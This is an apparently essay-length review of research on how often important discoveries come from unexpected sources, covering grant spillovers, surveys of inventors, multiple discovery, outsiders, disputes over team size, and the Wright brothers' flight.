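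Simply comparing well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones would be misleading, because funders and companies may both be drawn to the same promising science. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using the way the NIH awards grants. Each institute ranks its applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, so the applications just above the cutoff are about as good as those just below. An area gets a windfall if more than half of its borderline applications happen to fall above the cutoff. The team compared the patents that followed from areas with larger and smaller windfalls.

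The team's preferred estimate is that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more company patents. When they split the patents by disease, they found 1.4 more in the disease area that received the money and 2.2 more in others. The two parts add up to more than the total, and the difference between them could easily be chance, since their standard errors are about 0.9 and 1.1. A simpler estimate that does not rely on windfalls gives 2.7 patents in the same area and 2.3 elsewhere. The team's summary that half of the patents were for other diseases seems about right.

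The team followed the research for decades, including its use by people who had no part in it, which gave it more chances to end up in another area. An institute is a much broader label than one of the NIH's categories, so one might otherwise expect less crossing here than among papers. Patents also draw on many sources. The average patent linked to NIH research had connections to seven institutes, only one of which could be its primary area. The other six had all contributed to something outside their own area, even if the inventors were simply looking for whatever was useful.

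Some drugs drew on research into other diseases. In an earlier draft of the study, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) describe how the HIV drugs of the 1990s relied heavily on work that the National Cancer Institute funded in the 1950s and 1960s, when many scientists were looking for viruses that cause cancer. HIV was unknown then, so none of that work could have been aimed at it. Gleevec, a leukemia drug, eventually came out of its maker's work with cancer researchers on drugs to block an enzyme that contributes to hardening of the arteries. It blocks a related enzyme in leukemia.

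Few NIH grants can be traced to an approved drug. About 43 percent had a link to some patent, but even after twenty years fewer than 5 percent had led to research cited in a patent on an approved drug. That 5 percent is also a rough ceiling on the share of grants that contributed to a drug for a disease they were not aimed at. The ceiling covers only direct citations, and some grants surely helped in other ways, for instance by training a scientist whom a drug company later hired.

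### What inventors and scientists report

Grant records cannot show whether anyone was surprised. Finding out requires asking the people who did the work. Nagaoka and Walsh (2009), in *The R&D process in the US and Japan*, surveyed inventors in both countries about patents that their owners had thought worth filing in the United States, Japan and Europe. Each inventor explained how one particular invention had come about.

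| How the invention arose | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| As the target of a research project | about 50% | about 50% |
| As a by-product that the inventor expected | 23% | 12% |
| As a by-product that the inventor did not expect | 3.5% | 12% |
| From an idea that did not come from research and development | 11% | 11% |
| Without any research and development | 11% | 14% |

American inventors reported unexpected by-products more than three times as often as Japanese ones. Nagaoka and Walsh suggest this may reflect the kinds of projects companies choose. About 24 percent of the American projects were meant to build a company's general technical knowledge, compared with 8 percent in Japan, and one would expect more surprises from such exploratory work. This difference can explain only a small part of the gap. Even the exploratory Japanese projects produced only 0.15 unexpected inventions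 for every planned or expected one, below the American average of 0.19 for all projects.

Inventors in Japan and the United States ended up with something other than their target about equally often, at 26.5 percent and 24 percent, counting both expected and unexpected by-products. They differed in how often they said they had expected the by-product, which may depend partly on how people in each country understand the question or how willing they are to admit surprise. The combined figure of about a quarter is more useful for studying advances that come from projects aimed at something else, because a by-product is off target whether or not the inventor expected it.

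More than a fifth of the inventions did not come from a research project. These were more common among improvements to existing products and processes, and Nagaoka and Walsh think many came from people in production and sales. An engineer who redesigns a valve because it keeps sticking is aiming at the problem the invention solves, but no list of research programs would include that engineer, so someone monitoring those programs would miss the invention.

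The survey also asked inventors to rank the economic value of their invention within its field. In the United States, unexpected by-products were the least likely kind of invention to be in the top tenth. In Japan, they were as likely to be there as the inventions a project had targeted. Inventions that involved no research and development did well in both countries, and in the American sample they did better than the targeted ones. These are the inventors' own rankings, but other patents did cite the top tenth more often than the bottom half, about twice as often in Japan and about 30 percent more often in the United States.

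Universities and firms with fewer than 100 employees together made 14 percent of the American inventions but more than a quarter of those in the top tenth by value, so their inventions were about twice as likely as others to rank that high. In Japan they made 7 percent of the inventions and 12 percent of the most valuable ones. These figures come closer to measuring outsiders by organization, although a company with 50 employees can be the recognized leader in its specialty. Large companies can also afford to patent minor ideas, which lowers the average value of their inventions but not the quality of their best work.

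Like the historical traces, this survey started from successes, because failed projects produced no patents to ask about. Unlike the traces, it included unremarkable successes. Projects that produced many patents were also more likely to be sampled than those that produced only one.

Scientists describe their projects as much less predictable than inventors describe theirs. Nagaoka, Igami and colleagues (2011), in *Knowledge creation process in science*, asked researchers in Japan and the United States about the projects behind papers from 2001 to 2006. About a third of the papers were among the most cited 1 percent in their field, and the rest were chosen at random. Roughly 2,100 scientists in Japan and 2,300 in the United States replied, about a quarter of those asked. Of the projects behind the highly cited papers, only 11 percent in Japan and 14 percent in the United States produced the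 expected main result by the planned route. In about 30 percent, the results went far beyond what the scientists expected.

A project can depart from its plan and still produce what it aimed at, as when a chemist's planned reaction fails and the chemist makes the intended compound another way. The survey therefore does not show that nearly 90 percent of top papers came from projects aimed at something else. A separate survey question covered serendipity, defined as finding answers to questions that the project had not originally posed. Many scientists in both countries reported this, and they did so more often the further their work had moved from the plan.

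Murayama, Nirei and Shimizu (2015), in *Management of science, serendipity, and research performance*, concluded from a survey of scientists in the two countries that such findings go with better papers on average. Teams whose leading scientist was also the manager tended to produce better papers, apparently because this left people free to follow up surprises. Large projects tended to produce more papers when one person managed and another led the research. A team may therefore have to choose between following up surprises and publishing a lot.

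Causation could partly run the other way, from a paper's fame to reports that its findings were unexpected. Researchers whose paper becomes famous have years to notice what else it answered, and an unexpected finding is easier to remember when it mattered. This result also seems to conflict with Aslan and colleagues' finding that the most cited papers were no more likely to have strayed from their grants. Both can be true, because a project can answer a question nobody had asked while still studying the same disease.

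### Why the rates run from a few percent to 70 percent

The lowest and highest of these rates describe different events. A study can cross from one category to another without surprising anybody. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of National Cancer Institute funding for research on cell division in frog embryos, which may also help people who study aging or how tissue regrows. A biologist could have predicted that when the grant began. Aslan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call unexpected may not have surprised the investigators. A surprising result can also stay within its category, as Charles Goodyear's accidental discovery about rubber did.

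Papers change a field much less often than they stray from their grants. Most have little effect on the subject they end up addressing, whether or not it was the one the grant was for. The 12 percent of American inventions that were unexpected by-products are mostly ordinary patents. Krauss's figure for famous discoveries is somewhat higher, at one in six, but the two samples are too different to conclude that luck becomes more common as discoveries become more important.

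The result also depends on whether one counts papers or grants. Aslan and colleagues had about 14 papers per grant. If each paper independently had a 13 percent chance of sharing no category with its grant, a grant with 14 papers would have a 1 − 0.87^14, or 86 percent, chance of producing at least one such paper. The true figure is lower, because papers from the same grant are not independent and some grants produce far fewer than 14. But the same research could be described as 13 percent off target by counting papers, or as mostly off target by counting grants with at least one such paper.

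None of these rates directly measures how often decisive advances come from outside the programs aimed at them. The inventor survey comes closest, and it suggests that roughly a quarter of ordinary patented inventions were by-products of work aimed at something else. The share would be higher for decisive advances if off-target work were more likely to be important, but the evidence on that is mixed. Scientists' reports of serendipity are associated with better papers, but the most cited NIH papers stray from their projects' aims no more than the rest, and American inventors rate their unexpected by-products below their planned inventions.

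If the NIH sample were typical of its fields, the most cited 1 percent of papers would number about 7,000, whereas Comroe and Dripps needed only ten advances to cover the most important progress in heart and lung medicine since 1945. Even if decisive advances came from outside much more often than ordinary ones, they would be too few to affect the averages in any of these studies.

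## How often several teams make the same discovery

Another way to study decisive advances is to start with discoveries that turned out to matter and ask whether anyone else was about to make them. If important discoveries usually have several independent discoverers, the leading groups will often be among them, so forecasters who watch those groups can see roughly what is coming even when another group gets there first. Suppose forecasters watch half of the groups able to make a discovery, and three groups make it independently. The chance that they were watching at least one of the three is 1 − 0.5^3, or 88 percent, but the chance that they were watching the first is only 50 percent.

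Even when several people make the same discovery, none of them may work for a leading organization in the field. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. Neither worked for an established engine maker when he had the idea, so anyone watching only those companies would have missed both men.

Multiple discovery also affects which advances count as decisive. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell's patent application for the telephone reached the patent office a few hours before a filing by Elisha Gray, so people would probably have had telephones at about the same time without Bell. When a second discoverer is that close behind, the first one's success affects who gets the credit and profits more than when the capability arrives. If nearly all important discoveries were like the telephone, very few would be decisive.

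### The lists and Merton's claim

Sociologists have been collecting cases of multiple discovery for more than a century. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 cases in a paper that asked whether inventions are inevitable. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* quotes their remark that the list "could be extended considerably". Robert Merton had about 260 cases by 1961. He also noticed that writers had been independently coming up with the idea of multiple discovery for generations.

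*Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on Merton's work, quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that seem to have only one discoverer. He thought singletons, rather than multiples, needed a special explanation. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who died leaving many discoveries that nobody knew about, and other scientists made them anyway.

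The words "in principle" make Merton's hypothesis hard to test. A scientist who reads that a rival has published the same result will usually drop the project, so the record may show one discoverer where there would soon have been two. This surely happens, but if every singleton can be explained this way, no number of singletons could count against the hypothesis.

The lists of multiple discoveries don't show how often such discoveries happen either. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that the lists show only that several people can have the same idea, because their compilers didn't try to survey all ideas. A list of 148 multiple discoveries would look the same whether scientists had made 500 important discoveries or 50,000.

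Merton knew that his evidence was incomplete. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know which scientists succeeded but rarely how many others worked on the same problem and failed. Funders at the time wanted to avoid "wasteful duplication", and Merton warned that if they paid only one or two teams to work on a hard problem, the discovery might become anything but inevitable, at least for a while.

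### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model that takes the failures into account. Imagine 100 teams that could each make a certain discovery, every one with a 1 percent chance and none influencing the others. On average, one team succeeds. But the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. When many teams each have a small chance, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution:

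chance of exactly k discoverers = μ^k × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here μ is the average number of teams that make each potential discovery, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (or 1 if k is zero). If there are 1,000 potential discoveries and μ is 1, then 368 are made by no team, 368 by one team, 184 by two, 61 by three, and 19 by four or more. Of the 632 discoveries that are made, 264 (42 percent) are made by more than one team.

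A historian who knew only about those 632 would find multiples everywhere and might conclude that discoveries are inevitable. Yet more than a third of the potential discoveries never happened. The model gives very different results for other averages:

| Average number of discoverers | Potential discoveries that nobody makes | Multiples among those that somebody makes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% |
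| 0.5 | 61% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% |

The psychologist Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, summarizes two studies in which he tested this idea. In the first, from 1978, the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in how many cases had two discoverers, three discoverers, and so on, both in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's. Simonton concluded that discoveries are improbable enough to leave a large proportion of total failures, and that luck plays too large a part for either great genius or social inevitability to be a tenable explanation. The second study, from 1979, covered 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. It compared genius, chance, and the *zeitgeist* (the intellectual climate of the time) as explanations. Chance did best, followed by the zeitgeist.

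In *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?*, Simonton (2018) recalls that when he was a graduate student, a sociology professor told him that multiples proved creative genius was not a legitimate subject for psychologists. The model counters that argument well, because it produces many multiples without making any discovery inevitable.

A good fit to the lists is little evidence about discoveries with one discoverer or none, because the lists contain only cases with at least two. Models that match the recorded multiples equally well can still give different numbers of discoveries that nobody makes. In the table, "nobody" means none of the teams in the model, and a later generation with better equipment may well succeed.

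### Counting ordinary papers and patents

Clancy brings together several studies that searched a whole collection of research for multiples instead of gathering examples. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 percent said this had already happened on their current project. Clancy reasons that if the average respondent was halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. The career figure is much higher because scientists do many projects. With a 2.5 percent risk each time, someone who does 40 projects has a 64 percent chance of being beaten at least once.

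Hill and Stein had unusually complete data on structural biology, the study of proteins' three-dimensional shapes. Structural biologists normally submit each finished model to an archive called the Protein Data Bank before publishing it. The archive usually keeps the model confidential until publication, so its records show when two teams were working on the same protein without having seen each other's results. Hill and Stein found that, for 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017, multiple teams made the discovery independently.

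Painter and colleagues studied ideas from outside a field by looking for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. A new word usually meant that somebody had borrowed a concept from another discipline. Of the 3,488 new words that came up again in a later year, 197 (5.6 percent) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks the true rate could easily be 2 or 3 percent, because the same author may have written both papers. If so, two people bring in the same outside idea about as often as two teams solve the same protein.

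Other methods give much lower rates. Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite together in the same parentheses, and found 10,927 pairs, about one for every 2,700 papers in the database. But the method works only for papers that have at least five citations and enough citing papers with full text available, so it must miss many simultaneous discoveries.

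Patents give the lowest rate. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened an *interference* to decide between them. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every case involved people independently making the same invention, this would be only 0.02 percent of the successful applications from roughly the same period.

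Many inventors may arrive too late for an interference, so Clancy also estimated how often somebody reinvents a patented invention over the following decade. Examiners later used about 14 percent of American patents issued from 1999 to 2007 to reject another application as not new. Clancy estimates that at most 57 percent of these rejections defeated the whole application, which gives a reinvention rate of about 8 percent. This rate could be too high, because some rejected applicants were probably adapting an invention they had read about. It could also be too low, because an inventor who searches the records and finds the idea already patented usually doesn't apply.

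### How long an idea would wait for someone else

Even when simultaneous discovery is rare, someone else might find an idea later if its discoverer gave up. Clancy's estimate implies that most ordinary ideas would then go unpublished for at least 20 years. Suppose a project takes a year and carries a 2 to 3 percent risk that someone else publishes first. If the scientist gives up and that yearly chance stays the same, the chance that nobody publishes the idea within 20 years is between 0.97^20 and 0.98^20, or 54 to 67 percent. If the project takes two years, the same risk is spread over a longer period, and the range is 74 to 82 percent.

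The calculation treats the chance as constant, and researchers can rarely check that assumption because people stop looking for a discovery once somebody has published it. Wars offer a partial check. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and scientists' citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended, though one might have expected their work to stay similar if the same discoveries had been inevitable everywhere.

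The Cold War separated American and Soviet mathematicians for longer. Borjas and Doran quote the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. But when Soviet mathematics became widely available, neither the number of American papers nor their citations changed much. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the border earlier, or both sides may have found them independently.

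Important ideas probably have more potential discoverers. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only information available before work on it began. They found that the more promising proteins attracted many more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins with multiple discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

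Clancy therefore repeats the calculation with an illustrative 10 percent chance each year that someone finds an important idea, and the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years falls to 12 percent. Even at that rate, half of the ideas would still be undiscovered after six and a half years. This matters to a forecaster who cares about timing, because a discoverer who brings a capability forward by that much has made a decisive advance. For a second team to have even odds of making the same discovery within six months, the yearly chance would have to be 75 percent.

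### Famous inventions and breakthrough papers

Historic inventions are closer than average papers to what a forecaster wants to predict. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, covering 1800 to 1970, and looked for independent rivals to each. He counted rivals who succeeded or nearly did, those who made serious attempts to build the invention, and those who only described it, if the description included a mechanism that might plausibly have worked. Of these inventions, 105 (55 percent) had a rival of some kind, and 72 (38 percent) had one who succeeded or nearly did. Stainless steel had seven discoverers in four countries. The rate varied little among electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions, and showed no clear trend over time.

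Some of the rivals would have been little help in predicting when an invention would arrive. In 1926, Julius Lilienfeld applied for a patent on a device like the transistor, but almost certainly no one could have built a working one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs found the patent when it filed its own in 1948. A forecaster who had read Lilienfeld's patent would have known roughly what was coming but expected it about 20 years too early.

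Potter could not always tell whether rivals were independent. He excluded Thomas Hancock, who made vulcanized rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's, but he usually accepted historians' claims that two efforts were independent. On the other hand, he may have missed some failed rivals, because they leave fewer records.

Potter's 38 percent is far above the 2 or 3 percent for ordinary papers, probably mostly because the inventions are famous. The figure does not show that famous inventions were inevitable, because in the Poisson model it corresponds to an average of about 0.9 discoverers per invention, and at that average about 41 percent of equally promising inventions would have no discoverer. Potter's figure also conflicts with a claim in legal scholarship. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley writes that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show "almost all"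 of them to have two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. In Potter's sample, 45 percent had no known rival of any kind.

Citation data have cast doubt on the Poisson model itself. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a new paper but no longer cite the work it was based on. They took 12,564 highly cited papers with a high index and looked for groups that had displaced the same earlier work, such as Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's reformulations of Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. They found more cases with many discoverers than a Poisson distribution predicts. The same was true of the protein structures and even of Merton's list, which Simonton had thought fit the distribution well.

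The disagreement over Merton's list is mostly about the few discoveries with many discoverers, since both kinds of distribution have far more pairs than larger groups. One likely reason the list has more large groups than the simple Poisson model predicts is that some problems attract far more teams than others, as Hill and Stein found with proteins. The model assumes that every potential discovery has the same average number of discoverers.

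When scientists give potential discoveries unequal attention, most of the discoveries they make can be multiples even if most potential discoveries go unmade. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 potential discoveries look promising and have an average of 3 discoverers each, while the other 900 look dull and have an average of 0.05. Scientists would make 95 of the promising discoveries, about 80 of them as multiples, but only 44 of the dull ones, nearly all as singletons. Multiples would then be 58 percent of all discoveries made, although 86 percent of the potential discoveries would remain unmade. Almost three-quarters of the singletons would be discoveries that had looked dull.

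Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are made by several teams rather than one, but their numbers don't establish that. They identified 624 multiples. Even if each involved four papers, about 10,000 of the 12,564 papers would not belong to one. Two papers can also displace the same predecessor without being independent. Li and colleagues give the double helix as an example of a multiple, with James Watson and Francis Crick as one team and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as the other. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data before they built their model.

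*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index also tends to miss genuine multiples. In November 1974 two teams of physicists, led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting, announced the discovery of the same particle. They published in the same issue of a journal and cited each other. Because later physicists usually cited both papers, the index treated each one as still depending on earlier work. The mutual citations reduced one paper's index from 0.80 to −0.64, well below the 0.2 cutoff that Li and colleagues used to select papers.

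Kim and colleagues developed an alternative that compares how later research uses each paper. They applied it to physics journals, matched papers from the same year that later researchers had used in the most similar ways, and checked the 80 matched papers with more than 300 citations. Of these, 34 came from independent teams that acknowledged each other's work, 30 came from authors who had spread one discovery over several papers, and 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. Fewer than half were confirmed as independent, which suggests that an automated count can greatly exaggerate the number of backup discoverers. The team checked only papers that already looked like multiples, so the results do not show how common multiples are in physics.

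### Accidents and discoveries that look important only later

If several teams often make the same famous discovery, the exceptions matter most to someone trying to anticipate surprises. Lemley writes that inventions made by only one person or team often come from an accident or an experimental error instead of a deliberate attempt to invent. Clancy instead points to ideas that are "important in retrospect but not in prospect". Few people work on an idea that nobody expects to matter, so if one of them gives up, it may be a long time before someone else makes the discovery. Either claim could be true without the other, because an accidental discovery can be obviously valuable at once and a deliberate one can seem trivial for decades.

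The evidence for Lemley's claim is thin, because it comes from a popular book by Steven Johnson, not from a count of singletons and their causes. Potter's data suggest that many singletons had nothing to do with accidents. In his sample, 118 inventions had no rival who succeeded or nearly did, but for 33 of those, somebody else had at least described the invention or seriously tried to make it. One of the 33 was the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia. Wilhelm Ostwald and others had also tried high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The remaining 85 could include many accidents, but Potter did not sort them by cause.

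Goodyear's vulcanized rubber fits Lemley's claim well, because it followed an accident and Hancock was not an independent rival. But Goodyear was trying to make heat-resistant rubber. So even if most singletons did come from accidents, this would not show that most came from outside the programs aimed at them.

Several people can also have the same lucky accident. A metallurgist might stumble on stainless steel, and Potter suggests that rust damage had prepared many people to see its value. Of the two scientists who independently noticed their rabbits' floppy ears, only one went on to make a discovery. If new tools lead to lucky discoveries, as Krauss argues, any laboratory that owns the tool could make the discovery if another misses it. A lucky discovery is most likely to be made by only one team when few people could have had the accident, or when few of those who did would have investigated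 it.

Clancy's claim has a sounder basis, though nobody has tested it directly. Hill and Stein's data show that scientists crowd into proteins that look promising in advance, which implies that fewer teams work on the others. A direct test would count the teams that had been working on each protein that looked unpromising but turned out to matter.

Potter doubts that Clancy's weak point poses much of a risk, because rivals were common even though his list includes inventions whose importance people recognized only later, such as electrical induction. But with an overall rate of 38 percent, there could still be a large difference between those inventions and the rest. If a quarter of the inventions were recognized late and only 10 percent of those had a successful rival, a rate of 47 percent among the others would give the same total. Potter calls this part of his evidence weak because he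 did not separate the two kinds of invention, which he thinks would be very difficult.

His sample also leaves out the cases that would matter most, because an idea that only one person had and nobody noticed is not on any list of historic inventions. Merton observed that others often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, and that a discovery with several discoverers is more likely to get attention. Penicillin was nearly overlooked in this way. Many bacteriologists had seen microbes inhibit one another, but few had a mold like Fleming's, and his paper attracted little attention for about ten years. During that time, a forecaster could have learned about penicillin from the published paper, but would have needed a reason to take it seriously.

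## Outsiders, newcomers and small teams

A forecaster who read Fleming's penicillin paper in the 1930s would have known that Fleming was a bacteriologist with no record of making drugs. Whether that was a reason to ignore the paper depends on how often outsiders succeed. This is hard to measure because most of their failures go unrecorded. One of the few records of both successes and failures comes from companies that pay strangers to solve their research problems.

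### Problems that had already defeated insiders

InnoCentive, which the drug company Eli Lilly launched in 2001, posts other firms' research problems online and offers a cash prize for solving each one. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) covers 166 problems from 26 firms. As many as 80,000 scientists had registered with InnoCentive, and 993 of them submitted solutions. The firms judged the submissions without knowing who had sent them and declared 49 of the problems (29.5 percent) solved.

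Some winners worked in fields far from the problem they solved. *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2007) describes a firm that could not explain an odd result in a drug study, even after consulting top toxicologists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field.

Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions to rate the problem from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, each step away from the field was associated with a 3.3 percent increase in the odds of winning. Over all six steps, a complete outsider's odds would be about 22 percent better than an insider's (1.033^6 ≈ 1.22). This estimate is only weakly significant, and it is not significant when people who worked in teams are excluded. The effect may also be larger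 than 3.3 percent, because the standard error looks like one for a change in probability rather than odds. An increase of 3.3 percentage points per step would be large, since only 12 percent of those surveyed had won.

Winners also tended to list fewer scientific interests than losers, so the typical successful outsider specialized in another field. Jeppesen and Lakhani treat women as outsiders to a mostly male establishment. Women made up 11.4 percent of those who submitted solutions and 15.2 percent of the winners, though only 9 women won.

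The firm's own scientists had already failed to solve most of these problems, sometimes after several years of trying. Because the usual approaches had failed, people who would try something unusual had an advantage. The study therefore cannot show who does best on a problem that no one has tried yet. Suppose a firm's staff solve 800 of its 1,000 problems. The firm posts the other 200, and outsiders solve 30 percent of them, or 60. Outsiders would then account for 60 of the 860 solutions, or 7 percent.

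The winners came from outside the firm and often from outside the field, but they were aiming at a problem the firm had chosen, described in two or three pages and set criteria for solving. The contests are a rare case in which the success rate of outside submissions can be measured. Of about 1,640 submissions, 75 won prizes, or fewer than one in twenty. The other 117 problems went unsolved.

### Researchers who cross into a distant field

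Most scientific problems come without a prize or a written description, so outsiders have to find them. In *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, Shi and Evans (2023) looked for signs of this in nearly 20 million biomedical papers, half a million physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. Their model predicts which topics will appear together in the next year's papers, and which journals those papers will cite together. A combination is surprising if the model gave it a low probability. They also measured what they call *expeditions*, using the distance between a paper's journal and the journals where its authors had published before.

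About 35 percent of biomedical papers by teams publishing unusually far from their own fields were among the most cited 10 percent of their year, 3.5 times the rate for a random paper. Unusual careers and unusual mixtures of people within a team made less difference. The association between publishing in a distant field and being highly cited was stronger in physics but absent in patents, perhaps because inventors cross fields so routinely that doing so no longer distinguishes them.

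This sample includes only papers that journals accepted. In the study's *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that many surprising combinations are "crackpot ideas", and that the few to get past reviewers are more likely to succeed for that reason. In a hypothetical case, if journals accept half of insiders' papers and 10 percent of those become hits, insiders produce 5 hits per 100 attempts. If journals accept only a tenth of distant outsiders' papers and 35 percent of those become hits, outsiders produce 3.5 hits per 100 attempts. Shi and Evans acknowledge that they could not study rejected papers and do not claim that expeditions cause success.

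Citations are also an imperfect guide to decisive advances. Nobel-winning papers in medicine combined surprising topics but cited a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. Shi and Evans think this is because the people who award prizes undervalue work that crosses disciplines. The pattern could also mean that the largest advances more often come from people who stay within their field.

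### The dispute over small teams

Small teams are not necessarily outsiders, since two people at a leading laboratory are as far inside as anyone. But a forecaster who watches large projects will miss more if small teams make the advances that change a field. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*. They analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software products, and the version that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2019 covers more than 65 million. They used the disruption index, the measure that Li and colleagues later applied to simultaneous discoveries:

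D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite a paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means the paper displaced the work it drew on, and a score near −1 means it developed that work.

Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent by citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent by disruption. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists working in teams of different sizes. But small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. The main exceptions to the overall decline were fields such as engineering and computing,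 where researchers publish mostly at conferences, and the data did not include conference papers.

In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026), Huang and Xie argued that the result is mostly an effect of longer reference lists. Larger teams cite more works, which makes it more likely that a later paper citing theirs will also cite one of those works. That moves the later paper from F to B and lowers the score. A longer list also increases R, which pulls the score toward zero. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, disruption rose with team size. Their new measure, which scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results, rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. It also separated Nobel-winning papers from ordinary ones much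 better than the old index did.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that the new measure labels almost every major advance disruptive. For example, a 1995 paper reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium atoms soon after another group had made one in rubidium. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, as one would expect for a follow-up, but the new measure gives it +0.61. The new measure favors famous papers because they have many references with fewer than half as many citations as the papers themselves, and a paper can never score negatively against such a reference. Suppose that 1,000 papers cite a discovery and 300 cite one of its minor references. Even if all 300 also cite the discovery, its score against that reference is (700 − 300) ÷ 1,000, or +0.4.

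By the same arithmetic, the new measure probably gives papers higher scores partly for being highly cited, and larger teams tend to collect more citations. But the reply does not fully support the original claim either. Lin and colleagues show that, among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams write more of the papers with the lowest disruption scores, but not that small teams write more of those with the highest. An earlier paper, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), did report that disruption falls with team size after adjusting for reference length, citations and date, but Huang and Xie cite other research in which such adjustments remove most of the link.

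Team size is a poor guide to where disruptive work will come from until researchers agree on which references should count. The survey of inventions avoids this problem. It found that small firms and universities made more than a quarter of the most valuable American inventions, which also means that larger organizations made most of them.

### Who enters when a leading scientist dies

All these studies cover only outsiders who tried. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied those who hold back. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, and compared their narrow subfields with similar ones whose stars were still alive. After a death, the number of papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent, and the number by everybody else rose by 8.6 percent. The rise made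 up for the fall within five years. The increase in papers by non-collaborators was largest, at about 38 percent, for those that became part of the top 1 percent by citations.

The increase came mostly from newcomers to the subfield rather than the star's old competitors. They worked on its central questions but drew mainly on research from outside it. The stars apparently kept them away more by reputation than by power over funding and publishing, since only three of the 452 had sat on grant-review panels in the five years before their deaths, and another three had edited journals. A field may therefore have few outside advances because few outsiders have tried, rather than because they have little to offer.

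Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that the newcomers radically disrupted the subfields they entered, and instead describe many small changes of direction. The newcomers were not necessarily beginners, either. An observer of the life sciences as a whole might already have known about many of them, but would have missed them by watching only the leaders of each subfield.

### Powered flight

Decisive advances are rare, so averages over millions of papers are weak evidence about them. Four famous cases show in more detail who had the funding, who succeeded, what each side knew and how long the winner's lead lasted.

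In 1898 the War Department gave Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, $50,000 to build a piloted flying machine. He was a sensible choice, since one of his unpiloted models had, according to the Linda Hall Library, already flown nearly 4,700 feet. But his full-size Aerodrome fell into the Potomac in October 1903 and again that December. Nine days after the second failure, Wilbur and Orville Wright flew at Kitty Hawk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud*. The brothers made bicycles for a living and had spent less than $1,000 by their own estimate.

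Langley and the Wrights had read much of the same literature. The pamphlets the Smithsonian sent Wilbur in 1899, when he wrote asking for reading material, included one by Langley. But they disagreed about which part of the problem was hard. Langley concentrated on power, and his engine produced about 52 horsepower to the Wrights' 12. For the structure, he enlarged his models, and the curator Peter Jakab told Smithsonian Magazine that a design that worked in the models could not hold together at four times the size. Quadrupling every dimension multiplies the wing area by 16 but the volume of material, and so the weight, by 64. The Wrights thought the hard part was control. They practiced on gliders, tested about 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel and added the engine last.
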